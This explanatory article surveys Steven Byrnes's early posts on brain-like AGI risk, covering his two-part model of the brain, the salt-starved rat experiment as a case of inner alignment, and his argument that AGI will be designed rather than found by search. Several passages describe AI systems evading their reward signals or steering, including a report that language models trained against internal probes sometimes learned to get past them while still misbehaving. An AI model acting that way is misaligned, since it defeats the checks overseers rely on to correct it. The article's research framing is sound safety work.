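# Steven Byrnes's early posts on the risk of brain-like AGI, 2019 to 2021

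## The posts and the two-part picture of the brain behind them

Steven Byrnes writes about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to understand new subjects and solve new problems about as broadly as a person can. He is particularly concerned with brain-like AGI, a machine whose learning algorithm works on some of the same principles as the brain's, without copying any one brain. He thinks that engineers may well build such a machine and that nobody yet knows how to give it safe motives. Byrnes trained as a physicist and took up the subject as a hobby. By March 2021 it was his job, and he is now at the Astera Institute, a research non-profit. Most of his work appears on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum.

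Byrnes makes the argument in four early posts. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, dated 19 November 2020, starts from an experiment on rats that suddenly wanted salt. On 4 March 2021, he reviewed *A Thousand Brains*, a book by the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* followed on 23 March, and *My AGI Threat Model* on 25 March. He cross-posted *My AGI Threat Model* to the Effective Altruism Forum a day later as *A case for AGI safety research far in advance*.

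*Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*, Byrnes's notes on a podcast interview, was online by 22 July 2019 ("neuromorphic" means modelled on the nervous system). *Human instincts, symbol grounding, and the blank-slate neocortex* appeared on 2 October 2019 and already contains the main puzzle of his later work. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes says that the main threat he works on has stayed the same since 2019. Some of the details have not lasted, and since 2024 a note at the top of *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* has marked that post as deprecated and pointed to a replacement.

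### Terms

The posts use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of being shown the right answers. Suppose a parent gives a child a coin every evening that the bedroom looks tidy from the doorway. The rule for handing out coins is the reward function. After some weeks the child has learned which situations tend to lead to a coin, so a clear floor at five o'clock already feels promising. This learned estimate is the value function. The child also has a world-model, a predictive picture of how things are and what an action would lead to, which includes the fact that nobody can see under the bed from the doorway. Model-based reinforcement learning combines these, as when the child imagines pushing the clothes under the bed, predicts that this will earn a coin, and does it.

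Outer alignment is the question of whether the reward function expresses what its designers want. Here it doesn't, because the parent wanted a tidy room but gave coins for a room that looked tidy. Inner alignment is the question of whether the goals a learner picks up match the reward function. A child who happened to close the wardrobe before every coin might come to care about closed wardrobes, and keep shutting the door even when clothes covered the floor and it earned no coin.

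### Hawkins's case that the brain is simpler than it looks

Byrnes credits Hawkins with first getting him interested in the idea that neuroscience might lead to AGI. Hawkins invented the Palm Pilot, an early handheld computer, and went on to run Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex to build AI on its principles. The neocortex is the wrinkled outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans, it makes up roughly three quarters of the brain by weight and, unfolded, is about the size of a large dinner napkin and 2.5 mm thick.

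Many neuroscientists think it will take centuries to understand the brain well enough to copy it. They can point to the 180 distinct areas that one study counted in the cerebral cortex alone, and to the roughly 50,000 neuroscience papers published every year. Hawkins's first reply is that most of this complexity is in parts of the brain that aren't needed for intelligence. He divides the brain into a "new brain", the neocortex, and an "old brain", which is everything else, and argues that an engineer who wants intelligence can ignore the old brain. A crocodile finds its way around and cares for its young without a proper neocortex, but it shows nothing close to human intelligence.

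His other reply is that the neocortex runs one learning algorithm everywhere. An adult's neocortex contains intricate machinery for, say, recognising speech sounds, but on this view that machinery comes from learning. Similarly, gradient descent trains artificial neural networks by adjusting their weights step by step to shrink their errors. The procedure is fairly simple, but it fills a network with structure that no engineer designed. Someone building a brain-like AGI would need only the algorithm, because the system could learn the content from experience.

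Hawkins offers four grounds for this second claim:

- The detailed circuitry looks much alike in regions that handle vision, language and touch, and even across species, apart from varying proportions of cell types and an occasional extra type.
- The human neocortex expanded within a few million years, which is little time for evolution to invent many new mechanisms and plenty of time to make more copies of one.
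- In blind people the visual cortex takes on other work.
- People program computers and make ice cream, and natural selection never had occasion to favour either skill.

Rapid expansion and novel skills count against a long list of recent, special-purpose mechanisms, but they are compatible with a few old ones that all mammals share. Plasticity is more direct evidence because it shows one region doing another's job, though not necessarily equally well. Byrnes expected that visual tissue with motor nerves attached could control movement, but less well than motor cortex does.

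Hawkins's theory of the algorithm itself builds on a proposal that the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle made in the 1970s, that the neocortex consists of some 150,000 near-identical "cortical columns", each about a square millimetre in area. Hawkins adds that every column stores objects as maps, using the same machinery, including grid cells, that animals use to track their position in a room. Byrnes explains grid cells with a one-dimensional toy example. There are three groups of 9, 10 and 11 cells, with one cell active in each. Each step to the right activates the next cell in every group, returning to the first cell after the last. At position *x* the active cells are then *x* mod 9, *x* mod 10 and *x* mod 11. Because no two of 9, 10 and 11 share a common factor, the combination repeats only after 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 steps, so thirty cells can label 990 positions.

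A second type of cell, which Hawkins calls a displacement cell, would record how one map sits inside another, such as the map of a picture inside the map of the coffee mug it is printed on. If grid cell 2 is active and displacement cell 5 switches on, grid cell 7 fires, as if the circuit had added the two numbers. Each column builds a partial model of the mug from its own patch of skin or retina, and the columns settle on what the object is by something like a vote, which is why the title refers to a thousand brains. Hawkins believes the same scheme covers abstract ideas like logarithms, a claim Byrnes found sketchy.

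Byrnes's argument about risk requires that some learnable, copyable algorithm exist in the cortex, but it doesn't depend on these details. When a commenter asked about the specifics, he recommended another researcher, Dileep George, to anyone who would read only one author.

Hawkins has also been too optimistic about dates before. The blog post *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) reproduces a report in the trade paper EE Times in which he told an audience, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe." Five years later, in the podcast that Byrnes wrote up, he said under twenty years. By 2021 he had a framework with essential ingredients but too many gaps to be written as a program. His group has since turned part of it into software. In 2024 Numenta launched the Thousand Brains Project, whose open-source system Monty learns to recognise objects by moving a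 sensor over them. This tests the idea of many voting columns in practice, on a task far short of general intelligence.

### What similar tissue can show about an algorithm

Two patches of cortex with the same cell types in the same arrangement may not perform the same computation. A commenter on the October 2019 post illustrated this with an experiment in which researchers let an automated search configure a reprogrammable chip. The winning design relied on physical quirks of the chip that no circuit diagram would show. Regions of cortex might likewise look the same under a microscope but differ in some property that nobody has thought to measure.

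Byrnes gave three reasons for still favouring cortical uniformity. First, he argued that if regions did systematically different computations, evolution would have pushed them towards visibly different structures over millions of years. Second, he thought the algorithm was too specific for a region to depart from it and still work with its neighbours. On his account, each piece of cortex learns to predict its inputs and to favour what leads to reward, and these pieces join into larger ones that do the same. Third, he felt he could see how the algorithm explained planning, analogy and the rest of human thought, though he added that this was probably "just the Dunning-Kruger talking", meaning the overconfidence of someone new to a field.

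The first of these is a real but probabilistic argument. The second assumes much of what it is meant to support.

Another commenter pointed to selective deficits. Some people cannot recognise faces and others have specific trouble with language, sometimes from birth, while the rest of their thinking is intact. That looks like a mind made of separate modules. Byrnes replied that the modules could each run the same algorithm on different input. This is fair, but if uniformity is compatible with selective deficits, fewer observations could count against it.

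His version of the theory allowed exceptions. The algorithm's settings vary from region to region, and the genome probably lays down a rough wiring diagram that learning then refines. He doubted that this diagram explained much of human intelligence, partly because people who lose a piece of neocortex early enough in infancy often recover fully. After reading a book chapter on each side, one from *Rethinking Innateness* (1996) and one from Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate* (2002), he judged the theory "probably right, though not 100% proven".

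An algorithm could be uniform and still too complicated for people to understand, which would undermine Hawkins's timetable. A reader of the 2021 review asked Byrnes for the argument against this. Byrnes first mentioned that much of the processing happens in groups of about 100 neurons, then conceded that a circuit with few components can behave in very complicated ways. He put more weight on the range of things the algorithm has to learn, arguing that a single procedure that can learn to parse a scene, put on a shoe and design a rocket engine must rest on simple, general principles, such as that things are made of other things and that what has appeared once will probably appear again.

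All of this bears on whether people *could* build AGI from the brain's principles. Hawkins also makes the separate claim that they must. A critical *Book Review* of his earlier *On Intelligence* (2004) counts nine assertions of this second claim in the prologue and first chapter, but finds almost no argument for it. Hawkins himself raises the counterexample that cars are not modelled on cheetahs, and aeroplanes only slightly on falcons, and then simply disagrees with it. The reviewer adds that by 2020 machines could do more than half of the things the book had listed as beyond AI, using methods no closer to the brain. Byrnes's posts depend only on the weaker claim that the brain is one plausible route to AGI.

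### Byrnes redraws the line

Specialists object most to Hawkins's division of the brain into old and new, and Byrnes's review covers their objections at some length. One objection is that birds and reptiles have a pallium, which is closely related to the mammalian neocortex. The researcher Tegan McCaslin compared the bird pallium with the primate neocortex and found no obvious difference in intelligence when the number of neurons was equal. The neurons are arranged differently in birds, but their types and connections, which define an algorithm, may be similar. Another objection is that the neocortex doesn't work alone. The thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and hippocampus, all part of Hawkins's old brain, also contribute to human thought, and the human cerebellum and thalamus grew massively relative to the chimpanzee's, just as the neocortex did.

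Byrnes accepts all of this but still calls Hawkins "correct in spirit". He sorts brain regions by where their content comes from instead of by evolutionary age. The learning subsystem starts out with no knowledge, like a neural network with random weights, so it is useless to the animal at birth and becomes more useful as it learns. It includes the neocortex or pallium, the hippocampus, the amygdala, part of the basal ganglia, and parts of the thalamus and cerebellum. The other subsystem, which he later consistently called the steering subsystem, is mostly innate. It consists chiefly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and it sends the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns to want. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of how neuroscience might help make AI safe, reports his rough estimate that 96% of the brain learns from scratch.

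In *My computational framework for the brain*, a 2020 post, Byrnes called the neocortex a "blank slate". He later switched to "learning from scratch" to avoid confusion. The older phrase is misleading because, in his view, newborns have plenty of instincts, located outside the neocortex. His later series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* illustrates how the two parts of the brain work together. Human and squirrel cortexes run vaguely similar algorithms, yet the human's learns to navigate society and the squirrel's learns to store food. As a deliberate oversimplification, Byrnes suggests that the human brainstem sends the cortex a reward for high social status, while the squirrel's sends one for burying nuts in the fall.

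The new boundary survives the objections about birds and crocodiles, since a learning subsystem can be as old as the vertebrates, and that subsystem can also include the helper organs. But the boundary is harder to check. Comparative anatomists can settle whether reptiles have a pallium, but to settle whether the amygdala starts from scratch, someone would have to find out how much useful information its connections hold before any experience, which photographs of the tissue don't show. The two halves are also closely interconnected. One reader of the review, who had studied neuroscience for several years, described the brain as thousands of small loops running from neocortex through basal ganglia, hindbrain and cerebellum and back. He concluded that nobody could safely separate the neocortical functions from the rest. This objection is stronger against Hawkins than against Byrnes, who already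 treats cortex and basal ganglia as one system, though the hindbrain part of each loop crosses Byrnes's boundary too.

### How could a brainstem know about popularity?

The division doesn't explain how people come to want something as abstract as popularity, as Byrnes acknowledged in the review. The neocortex can work out whether someone is popular, but it is a generic learning algorithm with no built-in preference for popularity. The strong desire to be popular comes from the innate circuits, which are far too simple to represent what popularity is. Byrnes called this "a gaping hole in our understanding of the brain" and suggested it as a thesis topic. An engineer who wants an AGI to care about something abstract faces the same problem, so it is near the centre of Byrnes's work on safety.

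One reader saw the gap as a possible reason to abandon the division between cognition and motivation. Byrnes answered that he would reject cortical uniformity if the brain did something impossible under it, but that failing to see at once how the brain does something is hardly evidence against it. He also argued for a separate innate part because nothing inside an algorithm that starts from scratch can determine that making friends is good and meeting lions is bad, rather than the reverse.

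Byrnes's October 2019 post had already tried to fill this gap. Its example is a child who sees that Alice got two cookies and feels the unfairness of getting one. The learned concept is an arbitrary pattern of firing that the genome cannot have anticipated, so it is hard to explain how it reaches the innate circuit for indignation. Byrnes had decent answers for simpler cases. Sweet tastes reach innate circuits directly, and the cortex then learns to predict sweetness from chocolate. Newborns stare at any three blobs laid out like eyes and a mouth, apparently because of a crude innate detector, and within months the cortex has learned what real faces look like. For the cookies he offered only what he labelled wild speculation, in which the cortex reuses its model of the child's own feelings to represent Alice's. He also had the anatomy wrong, and a later note on the post corrects "amygdala"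 to "hypothalamus and brainstem" throughout.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a 2026 preprint that grew out of a November 2024 post, gives Byrnes's current answer, which he calls a sketch. It combines simple visual detectors in the brainstem, supervised learning in the amygdala (learning to predict a signal that arrives shortly afterwards), and brainstem control over attention and the learning rate.

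The fullest sympathetic account of the theory by someone other than Byrnes is an essay in the magazine Asterisk. It centres on what Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, circuits in the learning subsystem that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, innate circuits make a baby laugh when there are mild signs of danger, such as tickling, and no sign of real trouble. An assessor that receives the cortex's activity as input gradually learns which patterns come before a laugh. In an adult, those patterns can include ones evoked by a joke, so the innate circuit does not have to interpret the joke itself. There may be hundreds or thousands of such assessors, each tied to a different innate signal.

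Some evidence fits the two-part picture. Asterisk cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types lies in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution specified those regions in detail and left the cortex generic, so it is a new kind of evidence for cortical uniformity. But a count of cell types can't show what the cells compute, or that the cortex starts from scratch. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron feeding separate compartments of their learning centre, which suggests that brains with many specialised teaching signals are very old. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has traced hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animals to seek company. This is a social drive located where the two-part picture places such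 drives, although wanting company is much simpler than wanting to be admired.

Outside his own posts, people treat the two-part picture as a serious but mostly untested hypothesis. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* lists it as one pathway among several and highlights its practical proposal, which is to reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and install them in AGIs. The Asterisk essayist is an ally, having proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised training signals. Even he describes the theory as "far from validated in its details", and thinks that testing it properly would take brain-mapping megaprojects and probably more than a few years.

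## The experiment on salt-starved rats and what Byrnes inferred from it

Byrnes's two-part picture needs some way for simple innate circuits to respond to what the cortex has learned. In November 2020 he thought he had found an example in a study from the University of Michigan, where Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, made rats crave a taste that had always disgusted them. (Byrnes's posts date the paper to 2014, but it came out in February 2013.)

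### What the rats did

Twelve female rats took part in the behavioural tests. The salt solution was 9% sodium chloride, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats won't usually drink anything that salty, so each had a thin tube implanted in its mouth. During training, a metal lever slid out of the wall while a sound played. Eight seconds later, the lever withdrew and the salt solution squirted into the rat's mouth. Another lever on the opposite wall, with its own sound, was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing.

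The experiment was Pavlovian because the squirts arrived regardless of what the rat did. In a Pavlovian experiment, the animal learns that one event predicts another, whereas in an instrumental experiment it learns that its own action brings a result.

After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. The experimenters then injected them with furosemide, a diuretic, and deoxycorticosterone, a hormone. Together the drugs imitate the body's signals of severe sodium shortage, which laboratory rats on ordinary feed almost never experience. The next day the levers appeared again without any squirts, so the rats had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good.

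The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats were sniffing, gripping and nibbling it within seconds, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever. Over 80% of them also made the licking movements that rats make when something tastes pleasant. The experimenters squirted in the salt solution again only after this, and the rats showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as before. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, they had lost much of their interest in the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution in between.

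In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. Rats that saw the salt lever while craving salt had 1,700% more Fos than normal rats in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, and over 450% more in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. Craving without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. The groups were small, and the rise in the orbitofrontal cortex was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

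Fos also can't show that a region is necessary for the craving. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that dopamine neurons responded to salt differently depending on the animal's sodium balance, yet blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens left the appetite for salt intact.

The behavioural result is much firmer, because the change was immediate, large and specific to one lever. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to see levers as attractive. That can't fully explain the change, because the third lever would then have become attractive too.

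### Why learning from past rewards doesn't explain it

Byrnes rejected the obvious explanations. An agent that learns only from past rewards would have had to nibble the lever while short of salt and enjoy the result before it learned to do so again. The rats had never had that experience, and all their memories of the lever were unpleasant. They had never seen another rat near a lever, so they weren't imitating one. A reflex couldn't explain the behavior either, because the experimenters had invented the connection between a metal lever and salt water.

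He called this a case of inner alignment because the rats' innate reward function contained, in effect, a clause that makes salt good when the body lacks it, and the rats wanted salt at the first opportunity even though nothing in their lives had triggered that clause. An engineer would like an AI's goals to match its reward function in the same way in situations that never came up in training.

Byrnes later added the exception that an agent could behave like the rats if it could query its true reward function about imagined cases. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, can do this because it has the rules and can work out who has won in any position it imagines. Its successor, MuZero, instead has to learn to predict rewards from the ones it has received. A rat built like AlphaZero could imagine salt in its mouth, find out how rewarding that would be now, and go to the lever. One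 reader thought choosing dinner felt much like this, because you picture several dishes and get a sense of how good each would be.

Byrnes doubted that a brain could query its reward function about hypothetical situations. The true reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and calculations by millions of neurons, and he thought it unrealistic to simulate all of that. He also couldn't see how the cortex would submit the query. He proposed instead that reward depends partly on what the animal is thinking. The two ideas are closer than he made them sound, because an innate circuit that reacts to the thought of salt works like a query about a single quantity, which takes far less computation than a query about a whole situation.

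### Three ways to detect a thought about salt

The innate rule Byrnes had in mind was simply to send a reward when the cortex is imagining the taste of salt and the body is short of it. Explaining how the circuit could detect that thought is much harder, and it is the same problem as with the child and the cookies.

Byrnes's oldest hypothesis assumes that the cortex constantly predicts its own inputs. If the salt signal from the tongue enters at a known place, some neuron nearby should carry the prediction of that signal, and the genome could specify a connection from that neuron. He had no independent evidence for this, and what he knew about the cortex's outputs counted against it.

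He then considered whether the cortex might learn to report its thoughts. Suppose it has an output line, S, and receives a reward for activating S whenever the tongue detects salt. The cortex would learn to activate S routinely when the rat ate salt. Imagining salt would reuse the same pattern, so it would activate S too. The weakness is that a salt-starved rat could learn to activate S all the time, whatever it was thinking about, because that would also bring rewards.

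His favourite hypothesis adds a separate module that learns from the taste buds instead of from reward. The module takes input from a random assortment of neurons in the cortex. These neurons carry some of the cortex's latent variables, the internal quantities a learned model uses to represent concepts. Each time the tongue detects salt, the module learns to recognise the patterns that came just before. Imagining salt reactivates many of the same patterns, so the module also responds to the thought of salt and signals the innate circuit. The Thought Assessors in his later work are modules of this kind.

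Byrnes preferred this version because such a module would learn quickly and reliably, because it roughly fitted what he had read about the amygdala, and because programmers could copy it. These are mostly arguments about good design. The experiment can't distinguish between the three hypotheses, since they all predict that the rat will go to the lever.

In 2022 he conceded that the reporting line and the separate module differ less than he had thought, because the cortex can try to fool a separate module too. People can't salivate at will, but they can salivate a little by vividly imagining a salty cracker. Each time no cracker follows, the predictor behind the salivation is corrected and becomes harder to fool. He thought the cortex might still end up in control.

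### Paying for changes in expectation

Readers pointed out that if the thought of salt is rewarding in itself, a rat could sit and daydream about it. Byrnes agreed and changed the rule so that the reward at each moment is how strongly the rat expects salt at that moment minus how strongly it expected salt just before.

Here is how that works with some invented numbers:

| What happens | Expectation of salt | Reward |
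|---|---|---|
| The rat isn't thinking about salt | 0 | – |
| The idea occurs to it | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| The idea becomes a definite plan | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| It drops the plan | 0 | −0.9 |

The rewards add up to zero, so the daydream gains the rat nothing overall. Holding the thought at 0.9 earns no further reward. If the rat carries out the plan and eats the salt, its expectation also falls back to zero, but the reward from the taste makes up for the loss. Engineers use a similar method, potential-based reward shaping, to reward an AI for progress toward a goal without giving it a reason to go round in circles. In 2022 Byrnes still thought the rule was right in other contexts, but probably not for these rats.

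### Rival accounts

Berridge's group already had a formula for this kind of reversal. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, left the value learned from experience alone and let the state of the body adjust it when the cue reappears. The state enters as a positive number κ (kappa), which equals 1 if the body is in the same state as during training. The model has two versions:

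- multiplicative: value = *r* × κ + γ*V*
- additive: value = *r* + log κ + γ*V*

Here *r* is the learned reward that goes with the cue, *V* is the value of what comes next, and γ discounts that value for being later. The paper's simulations use a learned reward of −1.3 for intense salt and a κ of 5. If we ignore what comes next, multiplying the two gives −6.5, so craving salt would make the lever *more* repulsive. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, to the learned reward gives +0.3, which makes the lever attractive. With a positive κ, only the additive version can turn a disliked cue into a wanted one. Multiplying by a negative κ would also change the sign, but it would reverse the ranking of several salt solutions, making the most unpleasant one the most attractive.

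The formula describes the change in value without explaining how the brain produces it. κ has to rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever, so the brain must have stored more than the fact that one lever leads to something nasty. Dayan and Berridge (2014) built their account on this point in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*. Most computational theories had assumed that a Pavlovian cue carries only a stored value. Dayan and Berridge argued that the salt lever also calls up the saltiness of what is coming, and that the brain then recalculates what saltiness is worth in the body's present state. They called this model-based learning and acknowledged that nobody had yet written a full algorithm for it. Byrnes's separate module is one proposal for the missing part.

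Byrnes later objected that "model-based" covers two very different things, the world-model that the cortex learns and the innate circuits that make salt good for a depleted animal. The dispute is partly about words, since Dayan and Berridge also suspected that preprogrammed circuits below the cortex do the revaluing. They cite a 1982 experiment in which rats without a neocortex still revalued what they had learned about salt. That result fits poorly with Byrnes's 2020 post, in which the neocortex does the imagining. It fits better with his later version, in which the learning subsystem also includes the amygdala and striatum, which might learn the connection without the neocortex.

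*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the result without planning. Its learner keeps a separate value for each type of reward and adds these up, weighting each by how much the animal currently needs that reward. As an invented example, suppose a lever predicts one unit of salt, and the weight on salt is −1 for a well-fed rat and +1 for a salt-depleted one. The salt lever's value changes from −1 to +1 as soon as the weight does, while the sugar lever keeps its old value.

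The evidence from neurons is limited so far. In recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, some responded more to cues for food and others more to cues for juice. But the model shares its essential parts with Byrnes's, namely a learned prediction specific to salt and an innate weighting that depends on the body's state. The salt experiment alone can't distinguish between the two models.

### What Byrnes took back

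In the original post, Byrnes described the rats as carrying out a plan to get salt. He first wrote that pressing the lever released the salt water, until Berridge corrected him. In 2022 he accepted that the plan made no sense, because pressing the lever had never done anything. His new explanation was that when the brainstem receives a strong prediction of something good, it encourages whatever the cortex is thinking about at that moment. In the wild, that thought is usually about the cause of the good thing. In the experiment, the rat was looking at a lever that had just popped out of the wall, so it went over and nibbled the lever.

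Byrnes also changed his mind about where the separate module is. He had placed it mainly in the amygdala, but by 2022 he favoured circuits through the anterior insula and ventral striatum. These corrections remove the evidence for planning, but the original puzzle remains, because the value of the lever still reversed before the rats had ever enjoyed salt.

Byrnes now recommends his 2024 post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* instead, which compares the salt result with one that seems to contradict it. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then disconnected the lever and chain and tested the rats when the animals were thirsty but not hungry. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, but other rats that had previously been given sugar water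 while thirsty pressed the lever much more. So the rats had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty, whereas the salt-starved rats did not need any such experience with salt.

Byrnes explains the difference with two pathways through which a change in the body can alter what an animal wants. One runs through the value function, which can take thirst into account only if the animal has learned from experience what drinking is like when thirsty. The other runs through narrow predictors of particular bodily events, such as the taste of salt. In this second pathway, the prediction stays the same, but the innate circuits respond to it differently. A well-fed rat and a salt-depleted rat both expect salt when the lever appears, but the steering subsystem treats this as good only in the depleted rat.

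He suggests that the thirsty rats couldn't use the narrow predictors because those predictors work only at short range. The salt arrived at the moment the lever withdrew, while a rat that wanted sugar water had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and push open a flap. Balleine's early work supports this. Rats trained while hungry and tested when full kept pressing a lever for food, but they rarely opened the flap to get it. Perhaps they could smell the food behind the flap, but a follow-up study in 1995 also found that experience mattered less for actions closer to the reward.

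Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening after drinking too much wine. The next morning he set off to buy more watermelon, and felt ill only when he could see the stalls. In January 2026 Byrnes added that this account was too simple for humans, because once Dickinson had gagged on the fruit, even the idea of it would presumably have made him feel sick.

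In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, salt-starved rats pressed a lever more even though they had to walk to the salt water. The experimenters had trained one group with a lever that opened the door to salt water, and another with a lever that opened the door to plain water while the salt door opened by itself. Both groups pressed equally often. It seems that the cage reminded the rats of salt and made them generally excited. That explanation fits the idea that the expectation of salt didn't reach back to the lever, even though the extra pressing looks at first like a counterexample.

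Byrnes is still unsure whether the 2013 rats used the narrow predictors. They may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up and tasted a little in their feed, and their value function could have generalised from that. Rats do learn by accident in this way. When experimenters diluted the sugar water, thirsty rats pressed for it immediately, probably because it tasted like the plain water they had drunk when thirsty all their lives. If the rats had learned about salt in the same way, they had relevant experience and the argument by elimination fails. However, that experience would have had to outweigh some fifty disgusting squirts that followed this same lever.

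Other rewards can also lose their appeal immediately. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that when rats had eaten their fill, a cue for food quickly triggered less dopamine, even though the cue had not been paired with the food again. This makes it less likely that salt is a special case, though rats have often been full before.

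### The proposal for AI

Byrnes wanted to give an AGI a version of the separate module. The module would learn which of the AGI's latent variables go with some labelled property of its inputs, and the AGI would receive a reward when those variables showed that it was "thinking about the right things". He hoped that rewarding changes in expectation would make these thoughts become goals. In 2020 he said he didn't know whether this was a good design, only that it deserved more thought.

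One commenter objected to treating the rats as a success, because natural selection favoured rats that left many descendants but produced animals with no concept of descendants, only complicated machinery for wanting things like salt. Byrnes answered that he was comparing the programmer to the genome, which builds the innate circuits that steer a learner, not to the evolutionary process that shaped it. On that comparison the salt circuit succeeds, though its task is modest. Salt is a simple chemical, and the tongue supplies a correct label every time the rat tastes it. No comparable sensor exists for honesty or kindness, so engineers would have to label examples themselves, and a capable system might learn to satisfy the resulting detector without having the intended thoughts.

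In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried rewards of this general kind on language models, using small classifiers, called probes, that read a model's internal activity. In some experiments the models lied less or made up fewer facts, but in others they learned to get past the probe while continuing to misbehave. The outcome depended heavily on how accurate the probe was and how far the training let the model drift from its starting point.

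## Whether AGI will be designed by people or found by automated search

When Byrnes defended the salt-starved rats as a success for inner alignment, he compared the programmer to the genome. That comparison only works if people write the AGI's learning algorithm themselves. Others who worried about AGI often pictured engineers running an enormous automated search that would produce a generally intelligent program, much as natural selection produced the human brain. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that this probably won't happen.

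Training a program to play Pac-Man partly resembles evolution. The training involves two algorithms. The inner algorithm is the player, which takes in the pixels and outputs moves. The outer algorithm is the training procedure, which adjusts the player so that it tends to score higher. Natural selection likewise adjusted the brain, by way of the genome, so that animals passed on more of their genes.

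### Three ingredients

Byrnes defined the evolution analogy as three claims about how AGI will come about:

- People write an outer algorithm, which searches automatically for an inner one.
- The search does most of the design work. The inner algorithm might contain a whole reinforcement learning system that plans many moves ahead, while its programmers have no idea that it does either.
- The inner algorithm is an AGI by itself, with the outer one switched off. People can answer a hard question without first raising several generations of descendants.

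He predicted only that the three ingredients would not occur together. He fully expected engineers to use automated search for settings such as the learning rate or the number of layers, but people would still have designed the algorithm and would understand how it works. He also thought it likely that the outer algorithm would keep running while the AGI was in use, so the third ingredient would be missing.

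In the analogy Byrnes prefers, the genome corresponds to the source code for building and training an AI, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained system's behaviour. The engineers who write the code take the role of evolution. One reader wanted to add a row pairing evolution with the software industry, where better code outcompetes worse code over the years.

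An earlier version of the argument appears in Byrnes (2020), *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*. A mesa-optimizer is an inner algorithm that a search happened to find and that pursues its own goals. A steered optimizer follows Byrnes's two-part picture of the brain. People write the learning part, which runs once for a very long time while the other part steers it. Programmers can't write the goal directly into the code, because the system learns from scratch and has no concept of, say, a paperclip until it has run for a while.

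Byrnes had no idea whether human design or automated search would make a beneficial AGI easier to build, and he expected very hard inner alignment problems with both. A steered optimizer can learn how its steering works and avoid it, as people do when they refuse a drug to avoid becoming addicted. He wanted researchers to prepare for whichever route was more likely.

### What engineers have done before

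Byrnes expected people to design AGI the way they have designed other technologies inspired by nature. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics, then built things and tested them, rather than breeding generations of random designs and keeping the best flyers. The Wright brothers also borrowed ideas from soaring birds. Researchers into artificial photosynthesis use automated search only for narrow questions, like which molecule to put in a particular spot.

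A commenter replied that machine learning is the exception because it already depends on massive automated search, and that trained models had improved enormously while the training algorithms had changed little. Byrnes partly conceded the point ("Outside views only go so far") but said that the outer (training) algorithms had improved too. One example was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

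His second, more specific historical argument is that people had directly invented every well-known learning algorithm, and an AGI has to be a learning algorithm because it should be able to read a book and come away understanding the subject better. He explained this history by arguing that automated search suits programs that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier meets both conditions, because it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks and trees look like. A learning algorithm may need weeks on a supercomputer, and it is simple enough to write by hand because it rests on a few general principles.

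The obvious counterexample was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Given a few examples of a new task in its prompt, GPT-3 could often continue the task. Training had produced this ability without anyone programming it. One commenter suspected that Byrnes was in effect defining a learning algorithm as one that humans understand, which would make it unsurprising that humans had designed them all. Byrnes added a caveat to the post that GPT-3 does learn in a sense, but that this isn't the right type of learning for an AGI. His case therefore depends on his later argument about what kind of learning an AGI needs, and the historical record can't settle that question.

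Another critic accused Byrnes of ignoring research on searching for learning algorithms, and cited Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021), *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their search rediscovered temporal-difference learning when started from scratch on simple tasks. In this standard method, a system corrects each prediction of reward using the next one. When started from a known algorithm, the search found two variants that also worked on other tasks, including Atari games.

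Byrnes answered by estimating how much information the search had contributed to that paper's best algorithm. To run the algorithm, he would first have to write probably thousands of lines of code embodying what people already know about reinforcement learning. The search supplied one missing formula, which by his calculation contained at most 104 bits of information. It therefore chose among at most 2¹⁰⁴ candidates, or about 2 × 10³¹. That is a tiny fraction of all possible programs, and the researchers had deliberately made the search space large enough to include existing methods. They could also explain why the winning formula made sense.

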